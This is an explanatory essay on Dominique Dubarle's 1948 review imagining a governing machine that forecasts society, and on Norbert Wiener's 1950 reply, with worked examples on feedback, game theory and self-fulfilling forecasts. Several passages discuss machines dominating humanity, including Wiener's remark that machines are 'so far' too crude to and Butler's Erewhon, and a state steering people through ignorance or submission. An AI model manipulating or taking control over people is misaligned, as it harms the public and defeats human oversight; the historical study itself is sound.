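# Dominique Dubarle's "machine à gouverner" and Norbert Wiener's reply, 1948–1950

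## Cybernetics in 1948, and who Wiener and Dubarle were

On 28 December 1948 the Paris daily *Le Monde* printed a review of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar. Dubarle asked whether a machine could one day govern society. His *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, would be a state apparatus that collected data on a society, forecast its course and picked the best political decision. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener quoted the last third of the review and answered that the danger came less from the machine than from the people who would use it.

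Wiener (1894–1964) was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He arrived there around 1920, after a doctorate at Harvard and further study in England and Göttingen. In 1940, during the Second World War, he sent a memorandum on how to build fast computing machines to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American war research. Soon afterwards, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow began to work on the theory of aiming guns at aircraft.

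After the war Wiener refused to go on with such work. A scientist at a large aircraft company, who was working on guided missiles, had asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener's answer, *A Scientist Rebels*, appeared in the *Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he wrote, had made it clear that sharing scientific information is not always innocent. In his view, the atomic bomb had shown that scientists who do weapons research give unlimited power to the people they trust least. He did not expect to publish anything more that irresponsible militarists could use to do harm. Wiener admitted that his refusal achieved little in practice, since the paper belonged to a government body and his correspondent could get it there with enough effort. The same worry about who ends up controlling a technique runs through his later reply to Dubarle, whose review appeared almost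 two years after *A Scientist Rebels*.

Dubarle (1907–1987) was forty-one when he wrote for *Le Monde*. According to the French think-tank Futuribles, in its entry *DUBARLE Dominique*, he trained in mathematical logic and the epistemology of science, and was dean of the philosophy faculty at the Institut Catholique de Paris from 1967 to 1973. His books include one on scientific humanism and Christian reason (1953) and one on civilisation and the atom (1962). The journalist André Parinaud interviewed him as a professor of the philosophy of science in *la bombe atomique n'est pas la pire menace* ("the atomic bomb is not the worst threat"). Dubarle had made a similar judgement in 1948, writing that the new calculating machines probably mattered more than nuclear energy and the bomb. His background in logic is relevant because his first doubts about the governing machine were mathematical, and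 his moral doubts followed.

### The ideas in the book

Cybernetics was Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He took it in 1947 from the Greek for "steersman", which also gave English, through Latin, the word "governor". He did not know that the physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used *cybernétique* in 1834 for the science of government. The philosopher Mathieu Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, thinks the coincidence helped French readers shift cybernetics from signals and circuits towards management and decision. He already finds this shift in Dubarle's article.

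Feedback is the use of a system's results to correct its next action. A household thermostat compares the temperature of the room with the setting, feeds the furnace when the room is too cold and cuts the fuel when it is too warm. Nobody has to know in advance how cold the night will be. Wiener gives the algebra. Call the command X, and suppose that a motor multiplies whatever it receives by A. Send the motor's output back, multiplied by a factor λ, and subtract it from the command. The motor then receives Y = X − λAY, and its output is

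AY = AX / (1 + λA).

With λ = 1 and A = 100, the output is 0.990X. Halving the strength of the motor, so that A = 50, lowers the output only to 0.980X, because the correction makes up for nearly all of the lost power. But if λA reaches −1, the denominator of the fraction becomes zero. That can happen when the correction comes so late that it pushes the wrong way, and the system then swings back and forth, sometimes more widely each time. Wiener compared a badly designed thermostat to a patient with an injured cerebellum, whose hand overshoots a cigarette in one direction, then in the other, and never picks it up.

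The anti-aircraft predictor estimates an aircraft's future position from its past track. Wartime planes flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of a shell, so a gunner had to fire at the place where the plane would be some seconds later. The simplest forecast extends the present course in a straight line, but pilots under fire dodge, and one who dodged unpredictably would be very hard to hit. Wiener argued that a pilot's choices are limited because a sharp turn can make him faint or break up the plane, the controls take time to act, and a frightened man tends to do what he was trained to do. The track therefore has statistical regularities, and Wiener and Bigelow derived the operation on the past track that minimizes the average squared error of the forecast. They found that an apparatus sensitive enough to follow a smooth curve very closely would oscillate at small irregularities, so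 the best design depended on the statistics of the flights it would meet.

Dubarle would cite gun direction as proof that machines can forecast under uncertainty. Simpler predictors did direct guns during the war, but the more refined kind was never built into hardware because, Wiener reports, the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight. The mathematics survived, and the government used it to smooth data.

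Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other players do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded it with a book in 1944. In noughts and crosses, a player can reason backwards from the last move, each time choosing the square that leaves the opponent's best reply least harmful. Chess is too long for that, so in a note at the end of his chapter on society, Wiener sketched a machine that would look only two or three moves ahead, score the resulting positions and assume that the opponent always replies well. He expected it to beat careless players, lose to careful ones, and perhaps play as well as most people. The theory often yields a definite line of play for two players, but usually not for a large number, as in a society, because players form coalitions and then desert them.

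### Computers at the end of 1948

Triclot remarks that almost no computers existed anywhere when Dubarle wrote, and certainly none in France. He reserves the word for universal machines that store their own program. The first to run was probably a prototype at Manchester, in June 1948. His definition excludes the more famous ENIAC, completed in the United States in 1945. ENIAC was still fast for its day. Segal (2009), in *Programmer un pays*, quotes an East German philosopher who in 1958 put its speed at 250 multiplications a second.

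Dubarle's own description, which the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), gives a fair idea of what an informed reader knew. The American machines filled more than a hundred square metres. They added and multiplied twenty-digit numbers, performed millions of such operations in a very short time, and could solve in days an equation from physics that might take a skilled team years. One of them computed the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell spent in the air, while a good human calculator needed at least two days. Dubarle knew that all of this was numerical work on problems someone had already stated exactly, and he wrote that the technique was in its infancy.

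France had its own project. In 1946 the national research agency, the CNRS, set up the Institut Blaise Pascal, where Louis Couffignal ran a laboratory for mechanical calculation. Couffignal toured the American sites and came home convinced that the Americans were taking the wrong approach. He planned a machine that would work like an office full of human calculators, doing several parts of a computation at once, without a large memory or a stored program. The project ended in failure in 1952. Triclot believes that Dubarle took his technical knowledge from *Cybernetics* and a few articles by Couffignal and two colleagues in the popular science magazine *Atomes*. That mixture would explain why Dubarle, in his review, saw early that the new machines would process information of every kind and not only numbers, but missed the idea of one universal machine that can take on any task by changing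 its program. In Triclot's reading, he pictured something closer to punched-card office equipment on an enormous scale.

### What *Cybernetics* said about society

Wiener was already sceptical about applying his methods to society before Dubarle wrote. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, dated November 1947, he says that the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to turn his energies to the social and economic troubles of the time. He declined, first because good social statistics need a long run of figures collected under nearly constant conditions, and conditions change. The Bessemer process transformed the steel industry, and the motor car transformed the rubber industry. Combining figures from before and after such a change lengthens the series without making it more informative. Estimates in these fields also depended so heavily on expert judgement that Wiener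 thought a newcomer with a new mathematical technique should stay out of them.

Chapter VIII, "Information, Language, and Society", adds an objection about the observer. Astronomers cannot disturb the stars, and physicists are so much larger than molecules that they see only mass effects. Social scientists live on the same scale as the people they study and change them by studying them: "An investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market." Wiener concluded that the social sciences could never supply nearly as much verified information as the natural sciences do, and he told friends who hoped otherwise that they were too optimistic. His objection is close to the condition Dubarle would call the stability of prediction, which requires a forecast to stay valid even as people react to events and the rules they follow change.

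In the same chapter, Wiener used game theory to argue against the belief that free markets steady themselves. He treated the market as a game and argued that when many "perfectly intelligent, perfectly ruthless operators" play it, the theory predicts shifting coalitions and betrayal, with no stable outcome. He saw the same pattern in politics, diplomacy and war. But he also criticized the theory's picture of the players as "an abstraction and a perversion of the facts". Players are seldom all thoroughly clever and unprincipled, he argued. Usually some are knaves and others are fools, and the fools behave about as predictably as rats in a maze. Radio ratings, straw votes and opinion samplings let the knaves work out which message will sell a cigarette or a candidate. Wiener thought they had not yet perfected this, because nobody is entirely a fool or entirely a knave. In small towns, neighbours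 can also make a cheat's life unbearable. In his view, large societies lost that check because the press and radio, which ought to keep the community informed about itself, belonged to a few rich owners and attracted people who wanted power.

These pages are not entirely consistent. If social statistics are as poor as the introduction maintains, it is odd that pollsters and advertisers predict the public so well. Wiener does not discuss the difficulty. Selling a candidate next month probably takes much less foresight than steering an economy for twenty years, which would mean that manipulation can succeed where government by forecast fails.

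Wiener was even more pessimistic about power. He expected machines to devalue routine brain work as the steam shovel had devalued manual labour, and he had tried to warn the American trade unions, where one or two senior officials were sympathetic but could do no more. He thought scientists could not suppress the new techniques either, because that would only leave them to the least responsible engineers. Some of his colleagues hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh what cybernetics was adding to the concentration of power. Wiener replied that power always concentrates in the hands of the most unscrupulous, and in 1947 he saw only "a very slight hope" that his colleagues were right.

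Dubarle had very probably read these pages. Triclot traces the chess-playing machine in the review to the note that closes chapter VIII, directly after the remarks on social science.

### Publication and first reviews

A Paris publisher commissioned *Cybernetics*, which is why a Paris newspaper could review it so soon. In the spring of 1947 Wiener attended a mathematical conference in Nancy, and a colleague introduced him to Enrique Freymann, head of the scientific publisher Hermann. Freymann asked him for a book on his new field. According to Johnson (2014), in *'French' Cybernetics*, the manuscript arrived three months later, to everyone's surprise, and neither man expected it to sell well. Wiener also had to name the field for the book. He considered the Greek *angelos*, messenger, but dropped it because English readers would think of angels.

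MIT's press objected to the arrangement and tried to recover the rights. The two publishers agreed to release the book jointly in France and the United States, with Hermann keeping the international rights, and it came out on 22 October 1948. It was reprinted five times in six months, which was surprising for a book that mixes hard mathematics with philosophy. Dubarle introduced it to his readers as a new title in Hermann's scientific series and as the birth certificate of a new science. He also called Wiener one of the chief makers of the great calculating machines. This was generous, since Bush's office had given the 1940 memorandum no priority, and Wiener claimed only that its ideas were circulating at the time and that he might have helped to spread them.

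Dubarle's review of *Cybernetics* appeared on page 3 of *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, 67 days after the book was published. *Scientific American* and *Newsweek* had covered the book in November, and *Time* did so on 27 December. Triclot counts Dubarle's article among the very first reactions to the book from outside specialist circles, and among the first articles in the general press to discuss the new computers. The book was available only in English, and no French translation appeared until 2014, so many of the newspaper's readers had to rely on Dubarle for its contents.

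## Dubarle's argument for and against a governing machine

Dubarle's review was headlined "Vers la machine à gouverner…" ("Towards the governing machine"). Beneath the headline, *Le Monde* asked whether the mechanical manipulation of human reactions would one day create a "brave new world", using the French title of Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel. The first two thirds of the article cover the new machines and their likeness to the nervous system. In the last third, Dubarle argues that a governing machine is conceivable, then that it may not work, and finally that the conditions under which it would work are frightening. The reprint by Pièces et main d'œuvre has some scanning errors, but its wording differs only slightly from the passages Triclot quotes from a 1990 reprint.

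### From calculation to government

Dubarle starts from the big American calculators and says they are only one kind of machine in a larger class. He gives five other examples. One device would let a blind person read print by sound instead of Braille. Another would compile a bibliography on any question from all the libraries of the world. The anti-aircraft predictor was already in use. An office machine could run a postal cheque centre and, a little later, a bank. A chess machine could beat the average player, since it would never miss a mate in three moves and would foil any plan that looked only four or five moves ahead.

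Triclot traces the reading aid to the introduction to *Cybernetics*, where Wiener credits it to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and the bibliography and office machines to an article Couffignal published in February 1948. The list therefore mixes working equipment with proposals, and digital machines with analogue ones.

Dubarle says that all these machines collect data, work methodically on a set problem until they produce a solution, and carry the solution out if necessary. The result can be a decision as well as a piece of knowledge, and the rest of his argument depends on this. If a machine can decide what a cheque office should do next, there is no obvious size at which an organisation becomes a different kind of problem.

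Dubarle then turns to society, where economic life and public opinion seem to show some statistical regularity. A machine might therefore collect figures on production and markets and work out the most probable course of events, allowing for people's average reactions and the measures available at the time. He also imagines a state apparatus that covers every political decision, either in one state among several or in a single world government, which he thinks looks much simpler. Such a machine might make up for the obvious failings of politicians and their usual institutions, "for good or ill, who knows?" He does not mention Wiener's doubts about social statistics.

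The calculators of 1948 worked with exact numbers, but a governing machine would also have to reason from estimates of what is probable, because human affairs allow nothing more exact. Dubarle admits that this complicates matters greatly. He argues, however, that the anti-aircraft predictor proves that a machine can forecast under uncertainty, and that the chess machine proves that one can find the most favourable decision, at least within limits.

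Dubarle's two examples, the aircraft predictor and the chess machine, are rather thin proofs. The predictor forecasts an aircraft's position only a few seconds ahead, physics limits how the aircraft can move, and the pilot never hears the forecast. Chess has two players, fixed rules and a board that both can see. The examples show that a forecasting or deciding machine is not an absurd idea, which is perhaps all Dubarle needed at this stage, but they do not show that the methods would work on a society.

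### Ruin or cooperation

Dubarle compares government to the games that von Neumann had studied, but government has incomplete rules, a fairly large number of players and very varied data. The theory usually has trouble with many players, which Dubarle avoids by giving one of them an advantage that nobody else can match. A State with a governing machine would be the shrewdest player in every particular field and the only one able to coordinate all the separate decisions. Simply by playing the game, "without outside violence", it could then leave every other player in the *jeu de l'homme*, the human game, with a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan.

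He gives no example, so this one is invented. A mill owner can join the State's plan and earn 4, or stay outside it and sell his flour in the north or the south. The State has enough flour to flood one of these two markets. If it floods the market where he is selling, he loses 10 and goes bankrupt. If it floods the other market, he earns 20.

| The mill's choice | State floods the north | State floods the south |
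|---|---|---|
| Join the plan | 4 | 4 |
| Sell alone in the north | −10 | 20 |
| Sell alone in the south | 20 | −10 |

A State that has no idea where the mill will sell guesses right half the time. Staying outside the plan is then worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 20 = 5 on average, which is better than the 4 from joining, so the owner stays outside. If the State has a machine that predicts where the mill will sell correctly nine times in ten, staying outside is worth 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 20 = −7 on average, and the owner joins. The State has brought the owner into the plan only by selling flour, as any trader may, without sending police or passing a law.

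With these figures, joining becomes the better choice once the State's forecasts are right more than about 53 per cent of the time. This helps Dubarle's argument, because a modest advantage in information can be enough to get people to join.

But the owner can also defend himself in a way Dubarle does not discuss, by tossing a coin to choose the market, much as Wiener's pilot dodges at random. No analysis of his past behaviour will then predict the choice better than half the time, and staying outside is worth 5 again. To do better, the State would need surveillance to learn how the coin landed before the flour reached the market. A better forecasting machine would not help. In practice few people run their business by tossing coins, and most have habits, debts and regular customers that make their choices predictable.

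### Why the forecasts might fail

Dubarle did not expect a governing machine soon, and added "perhaps fortunately". He considered the volume of information it would have to collect and process quickly a serious obstacle, but thought that stable prediction was beyond anything people could seriously hope to master at the time. The rules of the human game are incomplete, and they can change very fast during play because each round creates new material circumstances and the players react psychologically to the results they see. Dubarle thought that this might make the mechanical manipulation of human affairs altogether fruitless.

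His example was the Gallup poll's forecast for the American presidential election of 2 November 1948, held eight weeks earlier. Time reported that month that, on the day before the election, the poll gave the Republican Thomas Dewey 49.5 per cent of the vote and President Harry Truman 44.5. Truman won with 49.5 per cent to Dewey's 45.1, so the forecast margin was wrong by 9.4 points.

Dubarle said only that the case "seems" to be a fairly good example, and his caution was justified. Gallup's explanations, in Time, were that Truman had won back voters from the third-party candidate Henry Wallace and had won many undecided voters. A caption in a history textbook, Macmillan's *Truman's 1948 Victory*, adds that the last poll took place two weeks before election day. All this fits Dubarle's idea that a situation can change faster than the forecaster's picture of it.

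The pollsters also had a simpler problem with their sampling. Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* notes that Gallup and his competitors Crossley and Roper all used quota sampling, in which each interviewer questions a set number of people. Interviewers who fill their quotas with whoever is easiest to approach can end up with too many supporters of one party. All three firms put Dewey ahead, and Roper's forecast was furthest off, with 53 per cent for Dewey and 38 for Truman. A faulty sample would give a wrong forecast even if no voter changed his mind. None of these explanations involves voters reacting to the polls, which is the part of Dubarle's objection that matters most for a governing machine.

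### Can a forecast survive its own publication?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern had made a similar objection in 1928, before he worked with von Neumann on game theory. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument that an authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so make itself inaccurate. For example, if a traffic service announces that a road is clear, drivers can switch to it and fill it up.

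In 1954 three economists showed that a published forecast can come true even if people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private forecast, which has no effect on events, from a public one, which may change them. If p is the published forecast and R(p) is the outcome after people react to it, the forecast comes true when R(p) = p.

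If p and R(p) both run from 0 to 100 per cent, R can be plotted in a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. The curve runs from the left edge to the right edge, and forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the curve has no gaps and must touch the diagonal at some point, where the forecast fulfils itself.

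For example, suppose a candidate's support is 40 + 0.2p per cent when the pollster publishes a forecast of p per cent. A forecast of 50 comes true, because 40 + 10 = 50. The pollster could find this number by trial, since a forecast of 45 would produce 49, a forecast of 49 would produce 49.8, and so on towards 50. But if something in the country changes so that support becomes 30 + 0.2p, and the pollster publishes 50 again, support is 40 and the forecast fails.

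Dubarle's objection concerns the change from 40 to 30. A self-fulfilling forecast, 37.5, still exists under the new rule, but a pollster who has learned only the old rule has no way of knowing that. Trial and error would eventually lead to the new figure if the rule stayed the same for long enough, but in a presidential election each trial takes four years.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting are those of private forecasts. This is a good answer to Morgenstern, who held that publication by itself ruins a forecast, but a weaker one to Dubarle, because rules that change with time can ruin a private forecast too.

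Later economists found other limits. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction R, including how far people will believe the forecast, so the correct figure may exist without anyone finding it. He also cites a 1964 extension of the model to farm prices, in which the price never settles if the published forecast is even slightly wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved economies a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

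Continuity is a large assumption as well. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's 1995 argument that real societies do not react so smoothly, so the 1954 result rarely applies. Thresholds are a common cause of abrupt reactions. If a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, a tiny change in the prediction can change what happens to the pupil.

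Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removed the need for continuity by letting the forecaster choose forecasts partly at random. In his example, an event's real chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point lower if it is more than 50. No single forecast can be right. But if the forecaster announces 50 per cent half the time and 50.1 the other half, the real chances are 51 and 49.1 per cent, and both the forecasts and the real chances average 50.05.

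Perdomo also proved that a forecaster can learn such a rule efficiently from experience. His main theorem assumes that people's way of reacting stays the same, so it doesn't cover Dubarle's changing rules. The algorithms he builds on don't need this assumption. Their average error shrinks over many rounds even if an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the forecast, which allows for rules that change at any time. This partly answers Dubarle, but a government has to choose this year's measures and gains little from knowing that its errors will cancel out in the long run.

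Forecasts that are correct in this sense can also be nearly worthless. In Perdomo's example, always announcing about 50 per cent leaves an average squared error of 0.25, no better than treating the event as a coin toss. Announcing 0 or 100 per cent would move the real chance to 1 or 99 per cent and cut the error to 0.01. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "steering", as opposed to "learning", for becoming accurate by pushing people towards behaviour that is easy to predict. Dubarle had seen the political form of steering in 1948.

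### The price of stability

Dubarle wrote that, as far as he could judge, only two conditions could make the human game stable in the mathematical sense. The first is that the mass of players is sufficiently unaware of what is going on and is exploited by informed players, who could even organise a way to paralyse the masses' awareness. The second is that people are sufficiently willing to leave the game to one or a few leaders, whom they privilege arbitrarily for the sake of stability.

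The later theory helps to explain why these conditions would work. People who do not know that anyone is forecasting their behaviour cannot react to the forecast, so it remains private in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense. Willing submission works because people believe the forecaster. Palacio-Vera calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. If nearly everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even where no correct private forecast is possible. A leader to whom everyone defers is in much the same position, since his announcement tells people what the others will do.

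The word "only" is too strong. Dubarle called his conclusion a hard lesson of cold mathematics, but his review contains no mathematics to support it. In the 1954 result, people know the forecast and react as they please, and it still comes true because their reaction is continuous and the forecaster knows it. Palacio-Vera adds another case in which nobody is ignorant or obedient. His "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded. With enough hermits in a group, the outcome settles, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe him.

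Dubarle had found two ways to stabilise a forecast, both of which a government could bring about on purpose, by hiding information or demanding trust. Other ways exist, but they depend on conditions that no government can order, such as a population that reacts smoothly and keeps reacting in the same way for decades.

Dubarle concluded that the century was hesitating between endless turbulence in human affairs and the rise of a "prodigious political Leviathan". Thomas Hobbes had used the name Leviathan in 1651 for the sovereign to whom people hand over their power to escape a war of all against all. Dubarle thought Hobbes's version a pleasant joke by comparison. He now saw a danger of an enormous world city, worse than hell for any clear-sighted person, in which a deliberate and conscious injustice, present from the beginning, would be the only possible condition for the "statistical happiness"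 of the masses.

The injustice seems to be the arbitrary privilege of the few who run the game, or the deliberate ignorance of everyone else. Dubarle objects that the machine would work with averages, which leave out the wrong on which the arrangement rests, and that anyone who understood this wrong would suffer from the knowledge. He does not say that most people would be miserable, and on average they might be content.

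Dubarle both imagined the governing machine and warned against it. The idea attracted him, and he called the rational conduct of human affairs one of the most fascinating prospects that the new science had opened. He feared a State that used the machine to corner everyone else, or a small group that kept the public ignorant so that the forecasts would hold. He did not fear a machine with a will of its own. He came closest to that idea when he compared machines with the nervous system and said that a flaw in the program can produce something like madness, with the machine caught up in absurd work until someone corrects it. He meant a breakdown, and he did not return to it when he discussed politics.

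Dubarle ended the review by suggesting that it might not be a bad thing if the teams creating cybernetics added a few serious anthropologists to their technicians, and perhaps a philosopher curious about such matters. He was well qualified to be that philosopher, and Wiener was already in touch with the anthropologists Bateson and Mead.

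## How Wiener quoted Dubarle and what he answered

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener called Dubarle's review "very penetrating" and quoted almost all of its last third, including the request for anthropologists and a philosopher. He left out Dubarle's survey of the new machines and the comparison with the nervous system, most of which came from *Cybernetics*.

### The editions of 1950 and 1954

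Houghton Mifflin published the book in Boston in 1950. Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*, an online list of editions, lists a French translation from 1952, so French readers could read the reply in their own language long before *Cybernetics* appeared in French.

Wiener revised the book in 1954. The historian Steve Heims, in his introduction to a 1989 reprint of the revision, describes the first edition as the more political of the two. In 1950 Wiener presented the book as a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings", by which he meant organisations where all orders come from above and no messages return. In 1954 he organised it around the effect of statistical physics on modern thought. He also dropped most of the closing attack on American politics, in which he had called the FBI a political censor. Heims regrets the loss of the first version's bluntness. He is not surprised that a publisher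 wanted a different emphasis in the year of the hearings against the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and notes that Wiener was busy with other projects and took little interest in the revision.

Wiener's reply to Dubarle is in chapter X of the 1954 edition. The quotations below follow that text, and the 1950 wording may differ. Wiener must have written at least one phrase after 1950, since it refers to what "the developments of the 1950s" had shown about game theory. His contrast between know-how and know-what is older. On the last pages of the 1950 edition he complained that it was "again the American worship of know-how" that held the country back, and "again" suggests that he had made the point earlier in the book.

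### What changed in translation

Wiener does not name a translator. The English follows the French closely, sometimes too closely, but changes the meaning in several places. The left-hand column of the table gives a literal translation of the French text that Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted.

| Dubarle's French, in literal English | The English in Wiener's book |
|---|---|
| economic phenomena or shifts of opinion | "the human phenomena of the development of opinion" |
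| the measures that it is possible to take | "the quantities which it is possible to measure" |
| a single government of the planet | "a human government of this planet" |
| the inadequacy of the heads and usual apparatus of politics | the inadequacy "of the brain" |
| the shrewdest player | "the best-informed player" |
| informed players | "a skilled player" |
| a fairly good example (the Gallup poll) | "a very good example" |
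| an enormous world city | "a great World State" |

The mistake about measures is the most serious. Dubarle's machine was to work out what would follow from the steps a government could take, which it must do to choose between them, but the machine in the English version takes readings and makes a forecast. Readers can recover part of the idea later, where Dubarle speaks of finding the most favourable decision. The English version also makes another sentence ambiguous. Dubarle contrasted the probabilistic reasoning that a governing machine would need with the exact reasoning of the calculating machines of 1948, but an English reader could easily take "modern computing machines" as his example of the probabilistic kind.

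The English also loses the allusion to Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose French title, *Le Meilleur des mondes*, literally means "the best of worlds". "The lovers of the best of worlds" therefore sounds like a joke about optimists. Dubarle was thinking of a society whose members are content because somebody manages them, which is close to the "statistical happiness" he described at the end.

The changes don't look deliberate. Turning several informed players into one skilled player brings Dubarle a little closer to Wiener's fear of a person or group behind the machine, but the other changes help neither man's argument.

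### From chess to war

Earlier in chapter X, Wiener describes devices that help people, such as an apparatus that would let deaf people feel speech as vibrations on their fingers. He then turns to machines with "very sinister possibilities", using a chess-playing machine as his example. He rates such a machine more highly than he did in *Cybernetics*, accepting the estimate of Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, that it could play at a high amateur level and perhaps at master level. Shannon's design would evaluate a position by control of the board and protection of the pieces as well as by the number of pieces. It would also calculate more than two moves ahead when the position was unsettled, for example by a check.

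Shannon had suggested that his work on a chess machine might be a first step towards a machine that evaluates military situations and finds the best move. Wiener warned his readers to take this suggestion seriously, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on games had made a deep impression in Washington. He then introduced Dubarle's article as an account of what might follow from the chess machine "grown up and encased in a suit of armor".

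Dubarle had not given the chess machine a military role. He used it to show that a mechanism can make a good decision, and the State he imagined gets its way without violence. Wiener later credits him with calling attention to the "growing military and political mechanization of the world", but the only military matter in the passage Wiener quotes is anti-aircraft fire, which Dubarle mentions as an example of forecasting. Wiener had the arms race in mind when he read Dubarle's article, which was about planning and manipulation.

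### The danger he denied and the dangers he saw

Wiener begins his answer by saying that he does not expect the governing machine to take charge of humanity by itself, because it is "far too crude and imperfect" to show a thousandth of the independent, purposive behaviour of a human being.

Wiener's denial is a judgement about the equipment of the time. He writes that the machine's weakness saves us "so far" from being dominated, and that it cannot "yet" take account of the great range of things people may do. He gives no reason why a machine could never do so, and a few pages earlier he had written that a chess machine that learns from its games was probably not very far off. Quoting the denial as his settled opinion about machines in general ignores the words "so far" and "yet".

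Wiener saw two real dangers. One is that "a human being or a block of human beings" may use machines, helpless in themselves, to increase their control over everyone else. A secret police that searches its files by computer would be an example. The other is that political leaders may control people by techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if they had been conceived mechanically. This second danger requires no machine, since a ministry could plan with pencil and paper for a million citizens as if they were all identical.

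### The argument from entropy

Wiener then explains why machines had not come to dominate people. He writes that their dominance presupposes "a society in the last stages of increasing entropy", where the statistical differences among individuals are nil. Entropy is a measure of disorder. When hot and cold water mix in a bath, entropy rises until the whole bath has one temperature. Wiener thought the universe was drifting towards this kind of sameness, and that living things and societies could resist it only for a time and in small areas. A society in which everyone behaved alike would be in a similar state to the mixed bath, and a machine could manage it because it would have to account for only one sort of person.

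The physics does not really support him. Even in water at a uniform temperature, molecules move at very different speeds, and nobody can follow a single one for long. Physicists can still predict the temperature and pressure because there are so many molecules that the differences average out. Statistical physics, around which Wiener had rebuilt his book, depends on this averaging.

It is also how insurance works. Suppose that an insurer has 100,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of dying during the year. It expects 1,000 deaths, and if the deaths are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is

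√(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 31.5.

The customers don't have to be alike. If half have a risk of 0.5 per cent and the other half a risk of 1.5 per cent, the insurer still expects 1,000 deaths, and the typical error is very slightly smaller. Dubarle had relied on such regularities when he wrote of people's average psychology. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener had found the foolish part of the public about as predictable as rats in a maze, which also differ from one another.

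Wiener could have given a better answer, which is that people react to events and influence one another. Suppose that a bank has 100,000 depositors, each with a 1 per cent chance of emptying their account on a given day. If they decide separately, the bank faces the insurer's sum and can expect 1,000 withdrawals, with a typical error of 31.5. But depositors talk, and they notice queues. If n is the number of depositors, p the chance that one of them withdraws, and ρ the correlation between any two depositors' decisions, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

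n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.001, a correlation far too weak to notice between two people, the typical error rises to about 316. A larger bank would not solve the problem, because at this correlation the error never falls below about 31 per cent of the expected number. Averaging therefore reduces the error caused by differences between people but hardly reduces the error caused by people imitating one another. Dubarle came closer to this difficulty than Wiener did, because he argued that the players' reactions keep changing the rules of the game.

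The entropy passage makes more sense as a warning about what a government might do. If its forecasts fail because people differ too much, it can try to make them more alike, for instance by giving them all the same schooling and news. Dubarle had named ignorance and submission as the two ways to make the human game stable, and uniformity would be a third. Wiener thought society had "fortunately" not reached such a state, though he again wrote "not yet".

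### A governing machine made of men

In Wiener's view, government agencies were already using von Neumann's theory to develop new ideas of war, economic conflict and propaganda, without waiting for Dubarle's apparatus. He believed that the Russians were studying the theory too, and had perhaps improved it by allowing for the players' psychological limits, especially how easily they tire. That would have corrected a fault he had pointed out in *Cybernetics*, that the theory's players were too clever to be real.

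Wiener concluded that "a sort of *machine à gouverner*" was already in operation on both sides of the Cold War. He meant a "mechanistic technique" suited to "a machine-like group of men" whose work was to form policy, rather than a single machine that made policy.

Wiener offers little evidence for this. He names no agency and no decision made using game theory, and he cites Soviet actions without specifying them. The comparison is also loose, because a committee that thinks about an enemy's best reply may collect no data on society and do very little calculation. But he does show how a machine too crude to govern could still be part of a mechanical government, because officials would supply the abilities it lacked. This also means that Dubarle's most frightening possibility, in which a few informed players move everyone else like game pieces, does not depend on any progress in computing.

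Wiener illustrates the point with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which machines that cannot act by themselves conquer mankind by using people as their organs. He advises readers not to take the novel too seriously, because nobody in Butler's time could understand how automata behave.

Wiener agreed with Dubarle that scientists need anthropologists and philosophers to help guard against these dangers. Dubarle had suggested this lightly, in the last sentence of a newspaper article. Wiener turned it into a demand that scientists understand human nature and its built-in purposes, and that they know "why we wish to control" people.

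### Know-what

Wiener thought the United States was poorly prepared for this last question. American newspapers had boasted of the nation's know-how ever since the atomic bomb, he wrote, but the country had too little "know-what", the ability to decide which purposes to pursue. He illustrated the difference with a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano. Within a week or two it was clear that the man was fascinated by the mechanism and cared nothing for the music. Wiener found this attitude admirable in a second-year high-school student, but it alarmed him in someone on whom the country's future depended.

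The distinction points to a problem with the governing machine that better forecasts would not solve. A player can use game theory to get the most of something, but somebody first has to put a value on each outcome. The designer of a chess machine gives it the aim of checkmate, but a State has no such fixed aim, so whoever chooses "statistical happiness" as the quantity to maximise has already made the most important political decision. Wiener does not apply his idea to Dubarle's phrase, though it is probably the best reply he had.

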